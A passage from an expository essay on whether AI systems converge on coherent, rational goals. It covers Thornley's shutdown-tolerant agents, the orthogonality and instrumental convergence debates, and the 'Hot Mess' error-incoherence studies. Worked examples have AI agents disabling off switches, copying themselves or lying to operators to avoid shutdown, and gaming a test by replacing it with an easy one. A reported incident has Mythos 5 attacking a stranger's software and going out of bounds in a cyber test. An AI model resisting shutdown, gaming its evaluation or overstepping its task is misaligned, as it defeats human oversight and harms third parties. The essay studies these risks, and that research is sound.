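Something similar applies if a developer makes the changes. But the developer already wants the system's preferences to match their own, and may have little further reason to care about coherence for its own sake.

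Grace replies to Shah by considering where an agent is likely to end up as it becomes more coherent. Suppose an agent will trade a red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, and sometimes loses balls as a result. If it becomes more coherent, it is more likely to settle on a price of about twelve blue balls than to start wanting one exact sequence of red and blue. It will want nearly the same things as before and waste less in getting them. Similarly, a company that replaced its chief executive every week, each with different plans, would achieve more if it settled on one of them.

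This is a plausible account of how coherence could make an agent more effective, and it explains why Shah's strangest utility functions are unlikely to arise from any real process. But the agent would not have to settle on a single price, because Thornley's policy would let it keep the whole range and still avoid a guaranteed loss. AI Impacts also acknowledges that the pressure may often be too weak to matter.

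A related idea is that AI systems become more rational as they become more capable. In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, Krueger (2019) names this view and doubts at least its strong form. Krueger's example is a program trained to classify data as accurately as possible. Some cases are ambiguous, so the program can't get a perfect score on the original test. If it pursued accuracy as an expected utility maximiser would, it would replace the test with an easy one whenever it could. In Krueger's experience, programs trained in the usual way don't seem to do this. If the strong view were correct, a sufficiently capable program would start to do so under enough pressure.

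Krueger suspects that an imperfectly rational agent will sometimes improve itself, but only up to a limit, just as someone who keeps adding one reaches larger and larger numbers but never infinity. Random changes and selection might take a system past a limit that it would never cross by deliberate self-improvement.

A reader of *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* offered an argument for the other side. Suppose an otherwise perfect reasoner is unalterably certain that 51, which is 3 × 17, is a prime number. If it builds a successor, it has no reason to install this belief, because it expects any good reasoner to reach the same conclusion. The successor then does the arithmetic and avoids the error. In Bales's example of the cycle, the designer wants its successor to share its preferences and can't rely on arithmetic to produce them, so it has a reason to build them in. Self-improvement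 may therefore correct an AI system's beliefs more reliably than it removes conflicts among its preferences.

Designers might try to keep a system safe by leaving out some part of rationality, such as long-term planning. Krueger warns that this could fail unexpectedly. OpenAI once trained simulated robots without internal memory, and thought that some of them used the position of their arms to store information. The researcher Abram Demski replied to Krueger that even a 1% chance that AI systems converge on rationality would have most of the practical implications of certainty. Krueger largely agreed, but would prioritise whatever reduces risk fastest over solutions that would give high confidence. Krueger also said that people's incentives to build goal-directed agents are a larger source of risk than any natural tendency towards rationality.

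### Training and competition

Training can remove an incoherence only if the incoherence lowers the system's score. Suppose the charity grades the swapping agent on each exchange separately, by whether the agent prefers the new itinerary to the old one. Every exchange passes, so training would reinforce the cycle. If the charity instead grades the agent on a whole month's spending, the wasted fees lower its score. But this helps only if the agent meets the three offers in the right order during training, and often enough for the loss to stand out from ordinary changes in fares.

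Long tasks with a measurable result therefore create more pressure than single answers, and adversaries that search for weaknesses create even more. But the pressure applies only to resources the grader counts. For example, an agent graded on fares could become very consistent about money but remain inconsistent about sleep.

Competition reduces the influence of exploitable agents only under similar conditions. In the debate about Shah's article, one participant imagined a pretend stock market for a class of teenagers who don't care about winning but badly want the displayed prices to match their favourite numbers. The market would be full of easy profits that nobody took. Another participant replied that those students would soon run out of money, leaving sensible traders to set the prices. Each is right about some markets, because the students lose their influence only if money determines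 who can keep trading and somebody wants the profits.

AI companies compete for customers, who mostly judge a model one conversation at a time, so a model that helps each customer can succeed even if its answers to different customers conflict. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, two of the newest models had less coherent forecasts than an open model from 2025, which would be surprising if there were a strong general pressure towards coherence. The pressure could grow quickly if AI agents began trading with one another for large sums, because each would face opponents that could find and exploit a cycle in its preferences within minutes.

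### Preferential gaps and the off switch

If incomplete preferences do not make an agent exploitable, designers might use them deliberately. Thornley proposes doing this to build agents that let people shut them down. Earlier researchers had looked for a suitable agent with complete preferences and found none. A useful agent with complete preferences will often prefer that someone press the shutdown button, or prefer that no one does, and either preference gives it a reason to interfere.

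In Thornley's proposal, the agent has preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths. Suppose the charity will switch off its booking agent after one day with a probability of 0.5, and otherwise after two. The agent would complete 10 bookings in one day or 20 in two. If it spent time disabling the switch, the chance of an early shutdown would fall to 0.1, but it would complete only 8 bookings in one day or 18 in two.

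- An agent that maximises the expected number of bookings gets 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 if it leaves the switch alone, and 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 18 = 17 if it interferes. It interferes.
- Thornley's agent compares 10 with 8 and 20 with 18. Leaving the switch alone is better for either length of time, so it does that. The higher chance of a second day counts for nothing.

This requires the further principle that one option is better than another if it is better for every length of time the agent might run. It also requires interference to have some downside for the agent. Thornley and his co-authors have trained simple agents in small simulated worlds to choose in roughly this way, and think the results are promising.

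The proposal could not work if every capable agent had to have complete preferences, so the dispute about the first premise has practical consequences. But an agent with incomplete preferences acts as if it had picked a utility function at random. If it filled the gaps in its preferences in a way that favoured running for longer, it would again have a reason to protect itself. A tester could look for this by improving one option slightly. An agent with a real gap between 10 bookings in one day and 20 in two days should still have no preference when the 20 rises to 21. If the extra booking makes it choose the longer run every time, it was only indifferent, and a slightly better offer could be enough to make it resist shutdown.

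## Does a rational machine have to have reasonable goals?

A booking agent that resisted shutdown so that it could make more bookings might be very good at achieving its goal. Many people doubt that a highly intelligent machine would keep such a trivial goal. They expect it to be clever enough to see that plane tickets (or paperclips, in the usual example) are not worth fighting its builders over. Whether this is reassuring depends on what "clever" and "rational" mean.

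### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. A brilliant machine could, for example, want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. We can therefore infer very little about a machine's final goals from its intelligence. Bostrom called this the *orthogonality thesis*, after the perpendicular axes of a graph. If one axis shows intelligence and the other shows final goals, nearly every point on the graph describes a possible agent.

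There are a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be unintelligent may not stay intelligent for long.

By "intelligence" Bostrom means something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids the word "rationality" in the thesis because some philosophers give it a "normatively thicker" meaning, under which a rational agent must also be sensitive to what is worth wanting. That thicker meaning includes much of practical reasonableness. Bostrom does not claim that the sand-counter would meet the thicker standard. He sets that question aside because he wants to predict what powerful systems will do, and a system can have enormous effects without being reasonable.

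The thesis concerns only what is possible. It doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely, or that designers could easily give a machine whichever goal they liked. The six-dollar agent is a small example of what the thesis allows. If the agent could search a billion itineraries a second, it would be far better at finding cheap tickets but would give no more weight to anyone's sleep than it does now.

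### From clever to sensible

The common reply is that a truly rational machine would see that counting sand is absurd, and stop. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a good version of this reply, about a machine that wants to turn people into paperclips. The machine would have to deceive people first, and might master human moral philosophy to do so, yet it would never use what it learned to question its own goal. Aaronson accepts that this is possible but denies that it is trivial.

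The reply begins with a machine that is rational in the instrumental sense and ends with one that is rational in the substantive sense, because it responds to good reasons for and against its ends. Three further premises would make this step sound:

- The goal is irrational, and not just strange or harmful.
- A machine that reasons well enough would recognise this.
- Recognising it would change what the machine does.

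Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the next. Even someone who finds each claim fairly likely should not be very confident in the conclusion. If they give a probability of 0.7 to the goal being irrational, 0.7 to the machine recognising this if it is true, and 0.7 to the recognition changing its behaviour, the probability that the machine gives up its goal in this way is 0.7³, or about 0.34.

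### Future Tuesday Indifference

The best-known example of an end that seems irrational in itself is Parfit's man who ignores Tuesdays, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He cares equally about his whole future, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs. He knows that he is the one who will suffer, that the pain will be worse, and that "Tuesday" is only a calendar label. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

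Part of his problem is structural, because a trader could exploit how his preferences change. Suppose he has an appointment for the mild operation on Wednesday. On Monday he would pay $5 to have the agonising one on Tuesday instead. On Tuesday he cares about that day's pain, so he would pay $100 to switch back. If he doesn't foresee the second offer, he ends up with his original appointment and $105 less.

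An agent's goals can be absurd even without this fault. Suppose the booking agent cares about travellers' comfort on every day except Tuesday, and this never changes. It would put someone through a sleepless Tuesday to save a cent. Its utility function gives discomfort on Tuesdays a weight of zero, and its preferences satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory. It still seems irrational to disregard one day's discomfort when it feels the same as any other day's.

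Parfit concluded that some ends are contrary to reason however well they fit an agent's other desires. *Moral realists*, who believe that moral truths exist independently of anyone's attitudes, can add that an agent with such ends is mistaken about one of these truths. On this view, if discomfort matters equally every day, an agent that disregards it on some days is wrong about what matters, and a machine that puts paperclips above people is wrong in the same way.

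A follower of Hume would answer that the agent has made no factual mistake. It correctly predicts how tired the traveller will be and gives that tiredness no weight. On this view, calling its indifference absurd only expresses our own concern about Tuesdays. Many ordinary preferences are arbitrary too, and people who prefer vanilla to chocolate can't usually justify it. But the comparison is not quite fair, because vanilla tastes different from chocolate, while pain feels the same on a Tuesday as on a Wednesday. Parfit seems right that something is wrong with the indifference, and it is hard to explain what without mentioning reasons.

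*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* points out that Bostrom's thesis resembles Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, but uses thinner concepts. Bostrom can therefore leave open whether Parfit's man is irrational. He claims only that the man could still be intelligent, which is hard to deny, since the man could be a first-rate chess player or run a successful company.

### Would the machine notice, and would it care?

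Some moral realists argue that any machine able to take over the world would have to be good at mathematics, and that a mind capable of discovering mathematical truths would discover moral ones too. But a machine can often find a mathematical error, such as the belief that 51 is prime, by checking its beliefs against one another. That method may not expose a strange value such as indifference to what happens on Tuesdays, because the value need never lead to a contradiction. If reasoning mainly makes a mind's views more coherent, a mind that starts with strange values may keep them and only make them more consistent.

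Realists can reply that people sometimes come to see that a goal is worthless just by thinking about it, without finding any contradiction. That may well be true, but people start with a great deal in common, including a dislike of pain whatever day of the week it comes, and a machine might not start with the same attitudes.

Hume held that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire. If he was right, a machine could believe that counting sand is worthless and carry on counting. Bostrom accepts that Hume's view would support the orthogonality thesis, but gives three ways the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. The machine might have a standing desire strong enough to override any moral belief. It might be highly intelligent without having the beliefs that would motivate it to act morally. Or it might be so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire.

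*The domain of orthogonality* objects that if moral truths are motivating in themselves, they rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph. Bostrom answers that a machine could be excellent at means-ends reasoning and still lack a faculty needed to grasp moral truths fully. A brilliant sand-counter would then still be possible, but the thesis would be less alarming. If every mind that had this faculty behaved well, designers would have something definite to try to build.

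### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI risk is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct the case as follows:

1. AI may well become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction.

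The premise about control concerns *general intelligence*. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a mind that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest, and such a mind would be hard to control. The premise about goals is the orthogonality thesis, which concerns *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find means to a given goal. Müller and Cannon think each premise is true in its own sense of "intelligence". But the conclusion follows only if the word has the same sense in both premises, so they try each sense in turn.

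If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes for moral reasons. Someone raised to care only about paperclips, for example, could come to question that goal. A mind that surpasses people in every domain should be able to do the same.

If both claims are about instrumental intelligence, loss of control looks doubtful. Programs already play Go better than any human, and they threaten nobody because their calculations cover only the board. A dangerous version would have to step back from the game and think about its power supply or its opponent's weaknesses. Müller and Cannon regard this ability as a mark of general intelligence. An adult playing chess with a small child may step back in the same way, remember that the point is for both of them to have fun, and let the child win.

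Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary Go program with superhuman instrumental intelligence. For the risk argument to hold, the program must work out that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, and that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but it must never conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary that the program could have the first two thoughts but not the third. They still think that badly designed or badly used AI could do very significant damage, but deny that the argument from superintelligence shows this.

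### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A machine that is good at achieving goals in every kind of environment will think about power supplies, people and even ethics whenever this helps. AlphaGo+++ could consider whether something is more important than winning at Go. If "important" means "important for achieving its goal", the answer is no, and a more intelligent machine would find it harder to believe otherwise, because intelligence includes not believing false things.

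Häggström describes how a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might consider whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. Changing goals would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps its original goal.

There are exceptions. In one example, a stronger machine threatens to smash the paperclip maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser rewrites its goal. The maximiser agrees for the sake of the paperclips.

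A moral realist will say that "important" should refer to an objective standard. Häggström imagines telling the Go program that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, and the program could agree but not care. It would have to care only if three disputed views were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that an intelligent agent that knows them must act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The three views are almost exactly the premises that the common reply leaves out.

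Even the Tall Order might not protect people. If the moral truth were that there should be as much pleasure as possible, a machine that acted on it might replace human brains with something that produced more pleasure per kilogram.

Häggström is right about the validity of the risk argument, because it can use "intelligence" in one sense throughout: "good at achieving goals in a very wide range of environments". Intelligence in this sense is broad enough to make a machine dangerous, and it does not restrict the machine's goals.

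Müller and Cannon's question about where the machine's thinking would stop is harder to dismiss. The paperclip maximiser keeps its goal because it judges every alternative by that goal, but this assumes it started with one fixed final goal. Häggström admits that this argument is somewhat circular, since such stable goals might be impossible if the Tall Order held. People seem to have many half-formed aims and no single standard for judging them, which is why reflection can change what they want. Häggström treats this as confusion that a superintelligence would not share. But an extremely capable machine could have aims as loose as a person's, and the orthogonality thesis itself allows for this.

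The risk argument also needs a premise about which goals machines are likely to have. Without one, it supports only a risk above zero. Häggström accepts this, though he estimates the risk over the next hundred years at roughly 10%.

### What would a machine with random goals do?

Bostrom tried to predict the behaviour of intelligent machines without knowing their goals. His *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some things are useful for almost any goal, so many intelligent agents will pursue them. His examples include staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. Bostrom assumes that the machine has goals and works out what would serve them, so his argument does not depend on money pumps.

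Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that a thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, also separates the claim that something is useful to have from the claim that it is worth pursuing.

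Gallow tests the claim about pursuit by imagining a perfectly rational agent, Sia, and giving every possible outcome a random score for how much Sia wants it. No outcome is expected to score higher than another, a score is as likely to be above the average as below it by any given amount, and the scores are independent of one another.

Given any two options, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. If its only options were to disable its off switch or leave it alone, there would be a 50% chance that it would disable it. Gallow finds three biases when there are more options or when choices come in several stages. The percentages below assume that all the scores come from the same normal distribution.

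- *Leaving less to chance.* Suppose one option has a certain outcome, while each of two others leads to one of two outcomes on the toss of a coin. Sia chooses the certain option about 37% of the time and each gamble about 32% of the time. Averaging two random scores makes extreme values less likely, so a gamble is less often the best option (and less often the worst).
- *Keeping options open.* Sia can take a prize today, or wait and take one of four other prizes later. Today's prize has a one in five chance of being its favourite, so it waits 80% of the time.
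- *Keeping its desires.* Sia can keep its desires and choose between two outcomes, or change them and get the one outcome that its new desires would select. It changes them only if that outcome beats both of the others, so it keeps them two-thirds of the time.

None of these is a desire for survival or wealth. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Sia will probably play, because playing can lead to more choices. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth but does not show that building a superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

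A reader of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow's 2023 draft of the paper, argued that when an agent can improve its technology or gather resources early on, doing so would help with the vast majority of random goals. Gallow answered that there are more plans that start this way but that they are also somewhat less predictable, and did not claim to know which effect would be stronger. The reader then objected that the result about pairs of options compares complete plans, whereas Bostrom's claim is about how plans begin. If 90 of 100 equally predictable plans start with improving technology, each plan is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, but there is a 90% chance that the favourite starts with improving technology. The objection seems good, because better technology usually makes more outcomes reachable, and a very capable machine might predict them well.

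Random scores are also a poor model of any goal someone would build into a machine. An agent that wants travellers to arrive rested gives similar scores to thousands of similar outcomes, while Sia's random scores follow no pattern. This mismatch weakens Gallow's reassuring results as much as the worrying ones.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) also uses decision theory and reaches a similarly mixed conclusion. The claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals has at least some truth, but it may not help us predict much, partly because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they would give it.

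### A million dollars for a stick of gum

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what gives an agent an instrumental reason to do something. Nearly all philosophers agree that the action must promote one of the agent's goals. The obvious explanation of "promote" is that the action makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but we then have to say more likely than what.

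Promoting a goal can't be defined as making success more likely than if the agent did nothing. Suppose a job applicant will get the job only by doing nothing. Doing nothing clearly promotes their goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin therefore holds that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. For almost any goal a man called Brett might have, cooking and eating people promotes it better than cooking and eating poison. His neighbours should worry about this only if he is likely to face that choice.

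Whether acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal also depends on the alternative. It probably does compared with acquiring nothing, but a machine will rarely have to choose between everything and nothing. The frightening version of the claim, that extreme resources promote almost any goal better than moderate resources do, is false for many goals. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million. Sharadin argues that Bostrom's conclusion is also unsupported if promoting a goal means making the world match it more closely.

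The argument works well for goals that a moderate amount of resources can fully achieve. But a machine that wants to calculate as many digits of π as possible can always use another computer, so extreme resources serve that goal better than moderate ones. More resources can also keep being useful for a goal with a limit, if the machine keeps trying to become more certain that it has succeeded. Sharadin is right that instrumental rationality does not recommend unlimited acquisition for every goal. Whether it does so for a particular machine depends on whether the machine's goals have a limit and how much weight it gives to small chances of failure.

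Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with states, which seek power but do not necessarily destroy their competitors and may care at least modestly about people in other countries. An AI could similarly want power, but not enough to drive humanity extinct.

Gallow's analysis supports goal preservation better than any other item on Bostrom's list, but *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to take the means to any of its goals. Deciding which goals to keep is a matter of rationality about ends, which Bostrom set aside.

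This point holds for the bare rule that one should take the means to one's ends, but it has less force against an expected utility maximiser, which uses its current utility function to evaluate every option, including changing that function. Suppose the six-dollar agent could press a button that would make it care about sleep from tomorrow. Pressing it would lead to more expensive tickets, which is worse by the agent's present preferences, so the agent would not press it. A prediction that machines will protect their goals therefore assumes that they will choose roughly as expected utility maximisers do, at least in choices about their own goals.

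### Models trained on human text

Bostrom's paper is from 2012, long before anyone built a general-purpose language model. Such a model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it would be strange to describe its goals as a random draw from all possible goals. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that models which mainly imitate people will have goals roughly like people's. It describes a current model consuming the world to recount a pile of paperclips as hard to picture. Bostrom had allowed for a related case, in which a digital copy of a human brain might inherit that person's motives.

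Imitation is only part of how companies now train their models. AI Frontiers points out that reasoning models go through a further stage of training that rewards correct answers to problems a program can check. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, learned in a similar way and came up with strategies that people found alien. Goals that began as human ones could drift in this stage. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, is more pessimistic, arguing that current methods can produce an enormous variety of final goals, which researchers can't easily predict or shape.

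Neither account fits the 2026 evidence perfectly. Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's software project began with an ordinary task that people had set, so it suggests that a model can pursue a normal goal with far too little regard for anyone in the way, rather than that the model had a bizarre final goal. The forced-choice experiments with GPT-4o also produced a ranking of lives by nationality that few people would defend, though the format may partly explain the result. Goals that come from human writing can still be bad, because people write about greed and revenge as well as kindness.

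These models know a great deal about what people find absurd, and their answers about negligence, consent and hidden fees often follow the same pattern as people's. A language model would have no trouble explaining what is wrong with Future Tuesday Indifference. This partly answers the question about recognition, but the common reply requires more. A model can report human opinion accurately without agreeing with it, and Mythos 5 attacked even when its own answers described the attack as harmful.

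The orthogonality thesis still applies to language models as a claim about what is possible. A developer could presumably train a capable one to save six dollars however badly that serves the traveller. The assumption of random goals does not apply to language models, so Gallow's percentages are little evidence about them in either direction. The convergence arguments are stronger for a model that plans over long periods towards a single measurable result than for one that answers a question and stops.

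Human-like goals would not remove the risk of conflict either. AI Frontiers notes that people compete for scarce resources, sometimes violently, and says that people and AI systems could do the same. It also describes an argument by Peter Salib, one of its authors, that a rational AI might hesitate to build a more powerful successor because it could not be sure the successor would share its goals. If so, two items on Bostrom's list, self-improvement and goal preservation, can conflict.

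Häggström's account of reflection fits language models badly if they, like people, have many loosely held aims and no single final goal. Such a model might reflect on a harmful aim and give it up, as Müller and Cannon would hope. It might also reason itself into giving up a good one, as Mythos 5 may have done when it decided that the stranger it was attacking was simulated.

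## Is an inconsistent AI less dangerous?

A paperclip maximiser is dangerous because it never loses sight of its goal. Current models are often more erratic, and one that handles a task well today may do something pointless when it gets the same task tomorrow. Some researchers find this reassuring. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. To cause a catastrophe by pursuing a harmful goal, an AI system would have to pursue it steadily through many steps.
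2. When models fail at long and difficult tasks, they mostly fail in different ways on different attempts.
3. More capable models will be like this too.
4. So a catastrophe of this kind is unlikely.

### Sohl-Dickstein's survey

The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that fears of a misaligned superintelligence assume it will be "supercoherent", pursuing one well-defined goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. People are apparently the cleverest creatures on the planet, yet they are a "hot mess" of changing and self-defeating aims. Sohl-Dickstein suspected that machines would also become less coherent as they became more intelligent. (*Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* doubts that most researchers in the field assume otherwise.)

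Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by surveying 14 acquaintances with research backgrounds. Some listed 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed utility function would explain their behaviour and how far they avoided undermining themselves. In every category, the more intelligent entities tended to rank as less coherent.

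This was a small survey of opinions, and Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot. The raters agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, perhaps because the question combined several ideas. A single simple goal would poorly describe a company with many goals, even if the company pursued each one well.

Sohl-Dickstein also saw that greater ability could make up for lost coherence. An agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that uses 80% of it applies 8 to its goals, while one with a capability of 100 that uses only 30% applies 30. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* thought the argument needed a further premise, that a more powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. That premise is hard to believe, because the survey's respondents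 ranked cleverer creatures as less coherent, yet people have driven many simpler animals to extinction.

### Dividing error into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to replace the opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and divided their error into two parts. *Bias* is the distance between the target and the model's average result. *Variance* measures how widely the results spread around that average. If we measure error as the average squared distance from the target, then

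error = bias² + variance.

*Error-incoherence* is the share of a model's total error across a set of questions that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose the charity wants travellers to arrive 60 minutes before a meeting. Its old booking agent gets them there 20 minutes early half the time and 40 minutes early the other half. A new agent gets them there 48 or 66 minutes early, equally often.

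| | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 30 minutes | 30² = 900 | 10² = 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| New agent | 57 minutes | 3² = 9 | 9² = 81 | 90 | 90% |

The new agent is more accurate and slightly steadier, but its error-incoherence is nine times as high because its bias fell much further than its variance.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

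Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, generally with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software problems with automatic tests, and questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. For the multiple-choice questions, they applied a similar division to the probabilities of the answers. They also trained very small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

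On all these tasks, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty might have explained this, since harder questions take longer, so the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

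The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions but higher on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. Error-incoherence on the hardest questions also rose with size in Gemma 3, another open model family, but not in Llama 3 on the general knowledge test. In the imitation task, bias fell much faster than variance as models got larger.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate error-incoherence. They expect the failures of advanced AI on difficult tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a stable wrong goal. In a summary of the work, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but causes a meltdown because it gets distracted by French poetry.

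*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests a different explanation for the effect of length. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one, whichever model produces it. The experiment does not rule this out, so its result is a weaker basis for predicting how future models will fail. Users still have a reason to be wary of unusually long attempts.

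### Why a better model can score worse

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a problem with the results on size. They invented sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the original study's code:

| The nine answers | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight right, one wrong | 1 |
| One right, eight giving the same wrong option | 0.125 |
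| Four right, three giving one wrong option and two the other | 0.997 |
| Three for each option | 0.94 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the highest possible error-incoherence, because its only mistake differs from its usual answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times scores much lower.

A model's error-incoherence on a set of questions is roughly the number of answers that differ from its usual answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to certain questions that a larger model always gets right. Those questions add to the small model's wrong answers but not to its variation, so they lower its error-incoherence. The larger model can therefore have higher error-incoherence even if it changes its answers less often.

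Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data with four other measures, including how often two attempts at the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. This undermines most of the evidence that larger language models are more erratic. The finding about longer reasoning is less affected, because the longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate, so a difference in the number of wrong answers is unlikely to explain it.

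Graham and colleagues also wrote 175 questions that a sensible agent should answer consistently, such as whether someone who has had four beers can drive home. They asked each question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers into incompatible positions. Sixteen OpenAI and Anthropic models, including the 2026 model Claude Fable 5, averaged the equivalent of 1.06 equally common positions per question, where 1 would mean taking the same position every time. But the models had little or no time to reason, so this test does not show whether newer models still become more erratic when they reason for longer.

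Models that researchers deliberately trained on narrow bad habits did much worse. One model trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions. When asked about unintended goals, it sometimes gave its goal as maximum power and sometimes as making the world a better place. Researchers use such models as stand-ins for misaligned AI, but they may learn little from them about a model that pursues a bad goal consistently.

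### Steady conflicts and random choices

Error-incoherence is different from having incoherent preferences. The swapping agent could make the same three exchanges and pay the same three fees on every attempt. Its preferences would form a cycle, but its variance and error-incoherence would be zero. The muddled agent could likewise write the same two conflicting notes every morning. GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts came close to this, since they were usually identical when repeated but still allowed a Dutch book.

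An agent's behavior can also vary at random without any conflict among its preferences. Suppose an agent prefers to keep running and has three equally good ways to prevent a shutdown. It might copy itself to another computer on one attempt, disable the off switch on the next, and lie to its operator on the third. Choosing at random among equally good options violates no axiom of expected utility. A tester who compared the methods would find a lot of variation, but one who recorded only whether the agent was still running would find none. Random play is sometimes optimal, as a commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* pointed out. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a perfect player chooses moves at random.

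The score also depends on the target. The six-dollar agent books the cheapest journey every time. If the target is the lowest fare, the agent makes no errors, so its error-incoherence is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If the target is a rested traveller, all its error is bias.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they need a well-defined target, which limits what they can measure about hidden or open-ended goals. They also distinguish a model's failure to meet its training objective from its designers' failure to choose the right one. They believe the objectives in their tasks were sound, but worry that a badly chosen objective would account for most of the error as models improved. A capable agent that has learned exactly what its designers mistakenly rewarded could pursue it very consistently, which is a large exception to the reassuring conclusion.

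### A large share of a small error

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is variance, but RobertM sees no reason to conclude that the model will not pursue a harmful goal. A researcher on the "Hot Mess" paper replied that this would be much better than having the two values swapped, because any goal the model had not learned in training would probably differ between copies of the model and change over time.

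The reply is reasonable for the behaviour the tests cover. But suppose a booking agent makes only occasional random slips until it gets a chance to steal the charity's money. Its error-incoherence would be close to 1 on every test before the theft. The researcher also answered that a deceptive agent counts as biased, since it consistently brings about an outcome nobody wanted. That is correct, but a test cannot measure that bias unless it gives the agent a chance to steal.

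Another of the researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. The team revised its summary, and the paper now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". The researcher also said that they had not studied whether a model's errors *within* one attempt are closely related.

An AI that is inconsistent across attempts could still be dangerous, because it could settle on a goal by chance at the start of each attempt and then pursue it competently. One commenter thought such an agent would probably lose track of its goal and choose another the next day. But an agent that keeps notes could write down its goal and return to it later.

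Inconsistency also does little to reduce the danger when an agent makes many attempts. Anthropic's Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs of the July 2026 cyber test. If each new run carried the same risk independently, the model would have about a 90% chance of going out of bounds at least once in ten more runs.

### How long must an agent stay on course?

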